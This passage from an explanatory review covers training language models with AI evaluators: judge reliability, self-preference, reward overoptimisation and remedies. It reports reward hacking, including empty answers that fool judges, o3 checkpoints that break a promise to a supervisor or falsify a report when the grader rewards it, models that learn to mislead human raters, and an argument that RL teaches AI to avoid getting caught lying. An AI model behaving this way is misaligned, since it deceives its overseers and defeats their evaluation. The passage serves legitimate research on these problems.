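| EvoLM | About 271,000 existing prompts | The judge, with 1.7 billion parameters | 500 policy updates, in phases of 50 | 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, against 67.5% with criteria from the untrained model |
| R-Zero | Generated by one copy of the model | The rule that the majority answer counts as correct | Three rounds | Average on mathematics tests rose from 42.6% to 49.1% |
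| Absolute Zero | Generated by the model | The program that runs code | A few hundred updates, without separate rounds | Average on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2% to 50.4% |

The EvoLM result is for Qwen3-8B, the R-Zero result for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the Absolute Zero result for a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The figures can't be used to rank the systems because the models and tests differ.

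Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, alternate between two phases. In the first, the policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and the judge scores them against the current criteria. In the second, the same model learns to write better criteria. To do this without human preferences, the method compares a current answer, $a^+$, with one from 20 to 100 updates earlier, $a^-$, and assumes that the newer one is better. Criteria $r$ for question $q$ earn the reward

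$$R = 0.7\,\big[J(q,r,a^+) - J(q,r,a^-)\big] + 0.3\,R_{\text{format}}$$

where $J$ is the judge's score and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the criteria follow the required layout and 0 otherwise. Criteria are therefore good if they help the judge tell the new answer from the old one. Li and colleagues also describe two other ways of making pairs, but they got their best result from the comparison with earlier answers alone.

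The criteria became more specific during training, and the share that named an expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For one geometry problem, they specified an area of 144. This lets a weak judge grade well by matching text, but the reward is then only as accurate as the model's own answer, as in majority voting. Assuming that newer answers are better is also risky, because if the policy began to deteriorate, the second phase would train the model to write criteria that favour the worse answers.

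EvoLM's average lead over the version with untrained criteria comes entirely from two coding tests, where it scored 12.5 and 10.1 points higher. It was slightly behind on the other ten tests. Training the criteria first and the policy afterwards also reached 68.3%, so training them together added only one point. Still, 500 updates produced no reported collapse. Using a conventional reward model to provide the rewards gave a much lower average of 59.7%.

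R-Zero has a weaker check on correctness because it uses the solver's majority answer as the answer key. As He and colleagues describe it, the question writer earns the most when the solver is about 50% confident. This keeps the problems challenging, but the majority answer to such problems is often wrong. In the original experiments, the questions got harder over the rounds, and the share of majority answers that were right fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. Most of the improvement in mathematics came in the first round.

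Absolute Zero avoids this problem because running a program gives the right output however hard the task becomes. The model writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program. The model then must predict the output, recover an input from the output, or reconstruct the program from examples. It gets a higher reward for setting tasks that it solves only occasionally, but no reward for setting tasks that it never solves.

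Performance also improved in mathematics, which wasn't part of the training, and the gain was larger than in coding. The self-made tasks may not account for all of this improvement. Ding cites a finding that even random rewards improve some pretrained models, apparently by bringing out abilities they already have. A comparison with random rewards, using the same starting model and number of updates, would help show how much the tasks contributed.

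## Tests of how reliable AI evaluators are

How long a training loop keeps improving depends on the evaluator's mistakes, as the worked example with fixed errors showed. For real evaluators, how often they are right about ordinary outputs is a separate question from whether they stay right after a policy has been trained to score well with them. Yang, Fu and colleagues recommend measuring the accuracy of the feedback separately from the ability of the policy, because the two can adapt to each other without any improvement on independent tests.

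### Accuracy on ordinary outputs

For most open-ended work, AI evaluators can only be tested by how well they agree with people, who also disagree with one another. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from MT-Bench, a test built on chatbot conversations. Two people preferred the same answer 81–82% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people 80–85% of the time. In medicine, OpenAI's HealthBench paper (2025) found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about whether a reply met a written criterion roughly as well as physicians agreed with each other.

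AI evaluators are better at matching people's preferences than at identifying correct answers. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of answers by the same model, one correct and one incorrect, so style offers few clues about which is correct. GPT-4o chose the correct answer 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, reached 75%. Results by subject appear below, alongside the tests that use human labels. Today's models would probably score higher, but the weakness on knowledge questions fits the earlier finding that models can't recognise facts they never learned.

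| Task | Evaluator | Evaluator's accuracy | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | GPT-4 | 80–85% | 81–82% |
| Knowledge questions | o1-preview | 66% | Answers known |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | 80% | Answers known |
| Mathematics | o1-preview | 86% | Answers known |
| Programming | o1-preview | 86% | Answers known |
| AI safety research proposals | Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 77% |

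AI evaluators can choose the worse of two replies even when the difference in quality is large. Yang, Hu and colleagues gave 20 models pairs of replies that two other models had scored at least 2.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. The best evaluator picked the higher-scoring reply 87% of the time, seven fell below 80%, and four were close to chance. Two of those four, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, are strong reasoning models. The test asked for a one-letter answer, so their results may reflect the format more than their ability to judge.

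### Judging research proposals

The last row of the table comes from a test of work that has no answer key. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. They built the test as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as why defences that do well on benchmarks fail against new attacks.
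2. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after the discussion. They also limited how often a proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

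Claude Fable 5 matched the researcher's choice on 60% of the pairs, the best result among 19 models. Baig and colleagues estimated human performance using scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Those scores matched the labels 77% of the time.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The best of 19 models guessing independently would typically also score about 60%, so that score alone is poor evidence of skill. Other results make some skill more likely. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

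In the other 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on only about four of these pairs, if the 60% and 69% figures come from the same settings. Models seemed to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 points.

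Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score was about 41%, but there were too few pairs for this to show that a model prefers worse proposals.

The human figure is also less reliable than it seems, because it depends on which judgements are counted. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement reached 68% for strongly confident judgements made after a discussion, and 77% only with the further filters. If researchers make independent errors equally often, 77% agreement means each is right about 87% of the time, so even a perfect judge would match only about 87% of the labels.

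The models had no discussion stage. In the *TASTE* discussion on LessWrong, one of the researchers behind the test agreed that it would be fairer to compare them with pairs of people who have talked. A commenter added that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion, estimating that the humans spent about ten minutes on each proposal. The disagreement among researchers is a more basic problem for training than the models' low scores. Where experts agree no more often than chance, their verdicts can't be used to check whether an evaluator is rewarding the right proposal.

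Models do better at research when experiments can correct them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks and let them design experiments one at a time, while a separate coding agent ran each one and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed the human experts, using compute an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The low scores on *TASTE* therefore don't mean models are poor at research in general. But an AI evaluator that rewards untested plans has to judge them before seeing any results, as the models in *TASTE* did.

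### Favouring one's own answers

Self-preference is an evaluator's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality justifies. Counting how often a model chooses its own answer can't measure this, because a strong model's answer is often the better one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but that much of this preference was correct. Harmful self-preference occurred mostly on questions that the evaluator had answered badly. For tasks without known answers, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured quality by the verdicts of three other models.

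Yang, Hu and colleagues instead compared replies of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' replies to 100 everyday requests, and the researchers treated two replies as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 out of 10. Each model then judged its own replies against equal ones by other models, once in each order. The bias is

$$\beta = \rho_{\text{own}} - \rho_{\text{other}}$$

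where $\rho_{\text{own}}$ is the share of pairs in which the model chose its own reply both times. The baseline, $\rho_{\text{other}}$, is how often it chose a particular reply both times when neither was its own.

| Model | Chose its own reply | Baseline | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
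| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed almost no bias. How well a model judged was a poor predictor of whether it was biased. Of the 13 models that did well on the pairs with a large quality difference, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others, and three showed no clear bias.

The method doesn't fully separate self-preference from a taste for certain kinds of answers. Each outside pair can count in either direction, so the baseline should be about half the share of pairs that the evaluator decides consistently. The baseline corrects for verdicts that change with the order of the answers, but a model that prefers long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. The method also relies on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge which answers are equal in quality. Three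 human experts agreed with these classifications in about 80% of deliberately difficult cases, which is reasonable support but leaves room for error.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a different control and concluded that earlier studies had greatly overstated self-preference. When the evaluator's own answer was wrong or inferior, they replaced it with another model's wrong or inferior answer. The evaluator didn't write the substitute, so if it favours the substitute just as much, the cause is difficulty with the question. Across 37,448 comparisons based on four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this correction.

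The remainder varied a lot between models. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62.0% probability of being better, compared with 42.7% for other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave almost the same probability to both, 35.5% and 35.2%. The bias is harmful in training whatever its cause, because a policy rewarded for a wrong answer learns that answer whether the evaluator favoured its own style or failed to detect the error.

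Self-preference also matters less in some training loops than in others. In GRPO, the same policy writes every rollout in a group, so a bonus that is equal for all of them disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. A bonus does distort training when the evaluator compares rollouts with text by other writers, as in Meta's pretraining experiments. It can also distort training within a group if it is larger for the most typical rollouts. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) attributes self-preference partly to evaluators treating probable text as good text, and rewarding probable text would push the policy towards sharpening.

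Yang, Hu and colleagues tried to reduce evaluators' self-preference by asking them to choose the better reply separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average in four strongly biased models. The reduction was 69.9% in LongCat and much smaller, on average, in the other three. Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms also reduced the bias, but that paraphrasing the whole text could reverse the effect.

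Studies disagree on whether evaluators show less self-preference when they write out their reasoning before the verdict. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. Using their stricter control, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped inconsistently and that Qwen models tended to get worse.

### Favouring a related model

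An evaluator can also favour outputs from a model related to it, which Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named preference leakage. It can arise when the evaluator wrote the policy's training data, when one model descends from the other, or when both belong to the same family. The policy picks up features of the evaluator's writing, and the evaluator then rewards them.

Researchers can measure leakage separately from quality by training two students, each on text from a different model, and having both models judge the students' answers. Suppose the first model picks its own student's answers in 60% of comparisons, while the second model picks that student's answers in 45%. Both judged the same answers, so a difference in quality can't explain the 15-point gap. Some of the gap could still come from the judges applying different standards, so a third judge or human verdicts are useful. Li, Sun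 and colleagues found leakage with several models and benchmarks.

Training on an AI evaluator deliberately creates this kind of relationship. A good score from that evaluator, or from a related model, is therefore weak evidence that training worked. Using a judge from another model family helps, but *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* warns that some bias may remain because different families learn from overlapping text. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) points out that outsiders can't easily find the problem because most developers don't disclose where their training data came from.

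### When a policy learns to please its evaluator

None of these tests used outputs from a model trained to earn the evaluator's approval. Such training favours outputs that the evaluator overrates. At first, the evaluator's score and the true quality usually rise together. Later, the score keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls, a pattern called overoptimisation.

In the 2020 OpenAI paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained policies to increase a reward model's scores, some more heavily than others. As this training increased, people liked the summaries more at first, then less. For the most heavily trained policies, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

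Measuring a full curve with people would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for true human preferences. They had it label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised answers against a small model and checked them with the large one.

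They measured how far the answers had moved from the starting policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. With $d$ for its square root, the true score for choosing the best of $n$ samples followed

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

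Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later damage. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance.

For the best of $n$ samples, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, choosing the best of ten samples raises the true score by 0.83. The gain peaks at 1.0 with about 150 samples, then falls to 0.81 with 10,000 and 0.38 with a million. The evaluator's own score keeps rising, so a developer who saw only that score would have no reason to stop at 150.

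Larger reward models and more training labels raised the peak in "true quality", so better evaluators let a policy improve further. But "true quality" in this experiment was also a score from a large model, so the curves would not show any failing that this model shared with the smaller ones.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. This often happened before the policy had finished one pass through its training data.

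Language-model judges that compare an answer with a reference can also be exploited. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy's answers shrank to short phrases with no solution in them. The judge, a small model, was accepting these phrases as correct. Similar empty answers also fooled large commercial models.

The reward also kept rising after accuracy had started to fall in 2026 runs by He and colleagues with majority votes and confidence rewards.

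Written rubrics make the standard more specific, but *MetaRubric* found that judges can still misapply them. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that errors among the highest-scoring answers cause most of the harm. Optimisation concentrates on those answers, so an evaluator that easily separates good answers from bad ones can still fail if it can't separate excellent from good. Its average accuracy on ordinary pairs of answers would hardly reveal this weakness.

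### How well the remedies work

One remedy is to require approval from several evaluators. In the earlier worked example, filtering with one evaluator raised accuracy from 30% to 66%. If a second evaluator with the same error rates must also approve each answer, and its errors are independent of the first one's, accuracy rises to 90%. But if the second accepts 60% of the wrong answers that the first accepted, accuracy rises to only 74%.

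In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment like Gao and colleagues', but with several reward models. They either penalised answers on which the models disagreed or used the lowest score any model gave. When choosing the best of many samples, this almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved the final result by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, it only reduced overoptimisation, but adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model eliminated it.

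Using several evaluators helps only if they make different errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models worked better together when they were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even so, the models trained against them exploited errors that all the reward models shared. Models from different companies may also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

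A penalty for moving away from the starting model is simpler, and most training systems already have one. Gao and colleagues found that it didn't improve the true score a policy could reach at a given distance from that model. Its effect was like stopping training early, which avoids the decline in the true score but doesn't raise its peak. Developers must also choose the right strength for the penalty, and they can't tell from the evaluator's score where the true score peaks.

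Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) explain in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when penalizing a policy for moving away from its original distribution might fail altogether. If the evaluator makes extreme overestimates often enough (a "heavy-tailed" error), the policy can earn a very high reward by producing a few wildly overrated outputs while staying close to that distribution. Its true quality then barely improves. The open reward models they tested seemed to have lighter tails, so this is a possible failure rather than a description of ordinary training.

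Developers can also retrain the evaluator on the outputs that fooled it. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 empty answers labelled as wrong to their judge's training data, and the judge then accepted almost no such answers. This fixes a known exploit, but a policy may find another. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi alternated between training the policy and retraining the reward model on its new outputs. Overoptimisation decreased with each round, but so did the gains. Each round needed new labels from the trusted source, so retraining reduces the need for human judgements only if something else can supply correct labels.

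Spot checks by people need fewer labels. If 1% of outputs exploit the evaluator, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one. In the earlier loophole example, the exploit grows from 1% of outputs to about 5% after four rounds, and 60 checks then give the same chance. People who check a small sample in every round could therefore catch a spreading exploit before it does much harm, if they can recognise it.

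Human checks of AI answers can be unreliable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to win human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. The training made the models more convincing but not more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming tasks. Human checks are much stronger evidence when people have enough time, reference answers or a way to test the output.

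### How many human labels an evaluator can save

Spot checks also let developers estimate how often a new model is right. An AI judge marks a large number of answers, people mark a few hundred of the same ones, and developers use the difference between the marks on those shared answers to correct for the judge's bias. The estimate is accurate on average even if the judge is biased, and it needs fewer human labels than using people alone.

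Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no method for correcting the judge's errors can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The reduction in their experiments was even smaller.

The reason is easiest to see when each answer is either right or wrong. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's marks and the correct marks. With an unlimited supply of judge marks and the best correction, the number of human labels needed falls from $n$ to

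$$n' = (1-\rho^2)\,n$$

If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge's marks are also correct 90% of the time, the number of labels saved depends on which answers the judge marks wrongly. A judge that accepts everything would be 90% accurate, but its marks would have no correlation with the truth and save no labels. If the judge's errors are split evenly between right and wrong answers, $\rho^2$ is about 0.20, and the developer needs about 800 labels instead of 1,000. In the best case, the judge catches every wrong answer and errs only by rejecting right ones. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and the developer still needs about 560 labels. As both accuracies approach 100%, the best possible value of $\rho^2$ approaches one half, so the limit is a saving of half the labels.

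A much better judge can reduce the number of labels needed even further. If its marks were correct 98% of the time, about 200 labels would be enough. Developers can therefore use a strong new model to evaluate an older one with few labels, but evaluating the strongest model is harder because no clearly better judge exists.

The theorem limits how much AI judges can help measure a model's performance, not how much a model can learn from them. Several of the fine-tuning experiments showed that a judge no better than the policy can still improve the policy. But a developer who removes people from the training loop still needs human labels or an external check to find out whether the model improved, and for the most capable models an AI judge can replace at most half of those labels.

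## Studies of what AI-judged training does to aims and reasoning

Accuracy tests show whether a model gets the right answers, but not why. One model might pass a programming test because it is trying to do what the user asked, and another because it is trying to guess what the test checks. Their scores would match, but they might behave differently outside the test. A model's "aim" here means the goal that best predicts what it does across many situations, and doesn't imply that it has wishes like a person's. If human text and judgements shape aims as well as abilities, replacing them with AI verdicts could make a model's aims worse in ways that benchmark scores don't show.

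### Imitation as a source of motives

Steven Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that language models aren't ruthless because they learned by imitating people, who mostly aren't either. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) He sees two explanations that work in practice for how an AI could find the actions needed to found companies or make scientific discoveries. The AI may do what a skilled person would do, and so pick up ordinary human restraint along with the skill. Or it may have goals about the future and search for actions that achieve them, which he calls consequentialism. He argues that reinforcement learning mainly produces the second kind of AI. The search uses any means that raise the reward, so "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying".

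Byrnes doesn't expect this of current chatbots, because he thinks their abilities still come almost entirely from pretraining. As partial support, he cites Yue and colleagues, who found that reward training mostly made a model's existing solutions more frequent. He worries instead about systems that go far beyond human data. He imagines millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make scientific progress as humanity has, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, which is close to a closed loop, Byrnes expects errors to accumulate. Keeping whatever worked is closer to the grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton favour, but it would select for results, and the influence of pretraining would gradually fade.

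How much this matters for AI evaluators depends on when they enter training. In fine-tuning, the policy starts with everything it learned by imitating people. A policy that starts from random weights and learns only from an evaluator's verdicts has no such background, so it could learn human restraint only through the evaluator.

One commenter on the essay replied that a system built on imitation might keep human-like goals even as reward training made it more capable. People pursue consequences too, and social instincts restrain most of them, so a model that had learned something like those instincts from text might be restrained too. Byrnes answered that language models can imitate a person well at one moment, but not how that person changes over a month of study, at least not in a way that would carry over to new subjects. The disagreement depends on whether restraint learned from text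 would survive a long period of learning from results, which nobody has tested with anything like the sealed box.

Human text expresses bad motives as well as good ones. It includes fraud, threats and propaganda, and pretraining teaches a model to continue these as readily as honest writing. Human judgements are also flawed. When Wen and colleagues trained models for human approval, the models became more convincing without becoming more accurate.

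An evaluator trained on human text seems to have absorbed human standards and to be able to apply them to every rollout, but it can enforce them only where it can detect a violation. If it marks down every lie it detects, a policy can earn full reward either by being honest or by lying only where the evaluator can't tell. Training a policy to imitate an honest writer does not reward undetected lies in this way.

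The forum discussion *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* includes a proposal to reward a good outcome only when principled reasoning led to it. For example, a second model could score the whole chain of reasoning against a written constitution. This AI evaluator would protect the model's motives, provided that the written reasoning reveals what drives the behaviour.

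### Why the starting point matters

Pretraining could also affect aims indirectly, by deciding which behaviour reward training has to work with. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies this possibility, including what it calls "rich-get-richer dynamics". The standard policy gradient gives a simple example. Suppose a model uses strategy $i$ with probability $p_i$, and training adjusts a number $z_i$ that determines this probability. If $r_i$ is the strategy's average reward and $\bar r$ is the average over all strategies, then

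$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Suppose a model solves a programming task in the intended way 40% of the time, succeeds by guessing what the grader checks 10% of the time, and fails the other 50%. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward $\bar r$ is 0.5. Both strategies earn the same reward, but the number behind the intended one rises at a rate of 0.20 and the one behind guessing at only 0.05, because the model uses the intended strategy more often. If the starting percentages were swapped, the number behind guessing would rise faster.

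On this account, human text can influence a model's aims long after the model has stopped imitating it, because it makes some strategies more likely than others when reward training begins. A policy trained from random weights would start without these tendencies, so chance would play a larger part in which rewarded strategy it learned.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether reward training changes whose preferences a model follows. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as how much a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Reward hacking is narrower, because a model could learn one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without any general tendency to think about graders.

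Reward-seeking is hard to observe because graders usually reward what users want. The researchers therefore taught models that the two disagreed:

1. They described an imaginary world in which OpenAI's code grader prefers one harmless style, such as double quotation marks, and users prefer single ones. A second description reversed the preferences.
2. A language model expanded each description into thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. These stated the preferences but didn't show any AI acting on them, so there was no behaviour to copy.
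3. One copy of the tested model learned to predict the first set of documents, and another copy the second. Each set came to about 20 million tokens.
4. Both copies received the same programming tasks, and the researchers counted how often each used the style in question.

The researchers used documents rather than a plain statement in the prompt because a capable model might take such a statement for a test. In early trials, models that learned about one authority's taste often assumed that others shared it. Setting two authorities against each other solved this problem.

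To compare the two copies, Højmark and colleagues use the difference in log-odds. Let $p_1$ be how often a copy uses double quotation marks after learning that the grader likes them and users don't, and $p_2$ how often the other copy uses them after learning the reverse. The gap is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

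To check the method, the researchers trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known authority, and then tried to identify that authority using the method. This worked in most cases. But a version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four tests, so small gaps should be interpreted with some caution. The researchers attribute this result mainly to that version's weak training.

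They then tested four checkpoints from different stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or fictional European regulations. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and uneven on some of the other tests. When neither authority was the grader, the gap changed comparatively little, though it should also have grown if later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better.

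The researchers found the same pattern with honesty, which matters more than quotation marks. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, even though the way to finish the task is to use it. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap in log-odds |
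|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't create the dishonesty. When the model learned that the grader valued honesty, the dishonesty nearly disappeared. The behaviour may therefore be easy to correct, but the result also suggests that the model would stay honest only as long as it believed a grader was rewarding honesty. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report, the gap was again small early in training and large later.

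Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's preferences. On short Python tasks, the average gap in how often the model wrote lists in the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to hack its rewards. In a similar version of Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The trend in o3 comes from a single training run, and vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, failed to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it isn't enough to overturn the o3 result, but it is some reason to doubt that reward training has this effect on every model.

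### Would an AI judge have the same effect?

The documents in the o3 experiments described the grader as an automated code checker, not as a language model giving opinions. The experiments measured how beliefs about such a checker affect behaviour and didn't compare training on an AI judge with training on tests. Bronson Schoen, one of the researchers, says that models in coding environments reason about a literal "grader" and search for it, and that this reasoning doesn't seem to refer to a human authority.

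The result still matters for AI evaluators because the mechanism requires only a reward that the policy can predict. An AI judge may be easier to predict than a hidden set of tests, since the policy and judge were trained on similar text and may be copies of the same model. But a judge that reads the whole transcript can penalize a broken promise, which an ordinary program test would not detect. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one rewarded by tests and the other by an AI judge, and measure the gap in both during training.

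### Varied tasks and a strategy that works everywhere

A model can earn high rewards without representing reward. In the extreme case, it could memorise a good action for every training task. *Physics of RL*, an earlier theoretical essay, suggests that varied training makes a model more likely to think about the grader instead of relying on habits of this kind.

Suppose a developer divides 10,000 training updates equally among different environments, each with its own kind of task. Habits specific to one task get 1,000 updates of practice if there are ten environments, but only ten if there are 1,000. A strategy such as "work out what the grader wants and provide it" could gain from all 10,000 updates in both cases, if practice on one task carried over fully to the others. It could therefore come to dominate even if it was rare at first. In simulations, the strategy needed more environments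 to dominate when its starting probability was lower, and each tenfold drop in that probability multiplied the number needed by a roughly constant factor.

Several assumptions favour this outcome. In the main examples, thinking about the grader starts with an advantage and carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skill. Every rollout in the model is also one of two types, and improvement in one type is assumed not to help the other, which the essay calls unrealistic. Perhaps the most important objection came from a commenter, who argued that arithmetic also works across many environments and isn't reward-seeking. Varied training may favour general strategies of every kind, including the reasoning skills that developers want.

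In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for studying why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework quantifies the training pressures behind these changes, and the researchers verified it across models and training pipelines. They aim to find the pressures that favour misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause. Such measurements could test the essay's suggestion about varied training, which is based on simulations.

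The essay's argument does not depend on the grader being an AI, but it is relevant to AI evaluators because they will probably make training more varied. A developer with a good AI judge can train on tasks that have no answer key, such as writing essays, giving advice and planning research. If one judge grades everything, a policy that learns that judge's preferences can earn more reward on every task. Using several judges with different preferences would reduce the benefit of learning any one judge's preferences, though the policy could still learn to identify which judge was grading it.

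### Subliminal learning

A model may also pick up traits that nobody rewarded. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their procedure. They prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences such as "845, 778, 982". A student model trained only on such numbers sometimes acquired the obsession, naming the cat as its favourite animal and producing remarks like "Purrfect!". Researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 4 billion.

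Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change $\delta$ to them. The student then trains to match the teacher's output on some input. If the matrix $J$ records how the output responds to each parameter, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J\delta$. With a squared-error loss and learning rate $\eta$, the student's first step is

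$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\theta\cdot\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The second expression can't be negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. The proof fails if the two models start from different parameters, because the same change affects each model differently. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found that traits generally didn't pass between models built on different base models.

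The proof gives the direction of the step but not its size, which could be too small to matter. The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, other ways of training a student may carry much less risk. The GPT results are hard to use as evidence on this because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

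In all of these demonstrations, the student imitated text that the teacher had written. Training on verdicts is different because the student writes the text, though similar algebra covers one special kind of verdict. Suppose the evaluator shares the student's starting parameters and rewards each output $y$ by how much more probable the evaluator finds it than the student did at the start. For a small $\delta$, that reward is about $\delta\cdot\nabla\log\pi_0(y)$, where $\pi_0$ is the student's starting policy. The first policy-gradient step then satisfies

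$$\Delta\theta\cdot\delta \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\!\left[\big(\delta\cdot\nabla\log\pi_0(y)\big)^2\right] \ge 0$$

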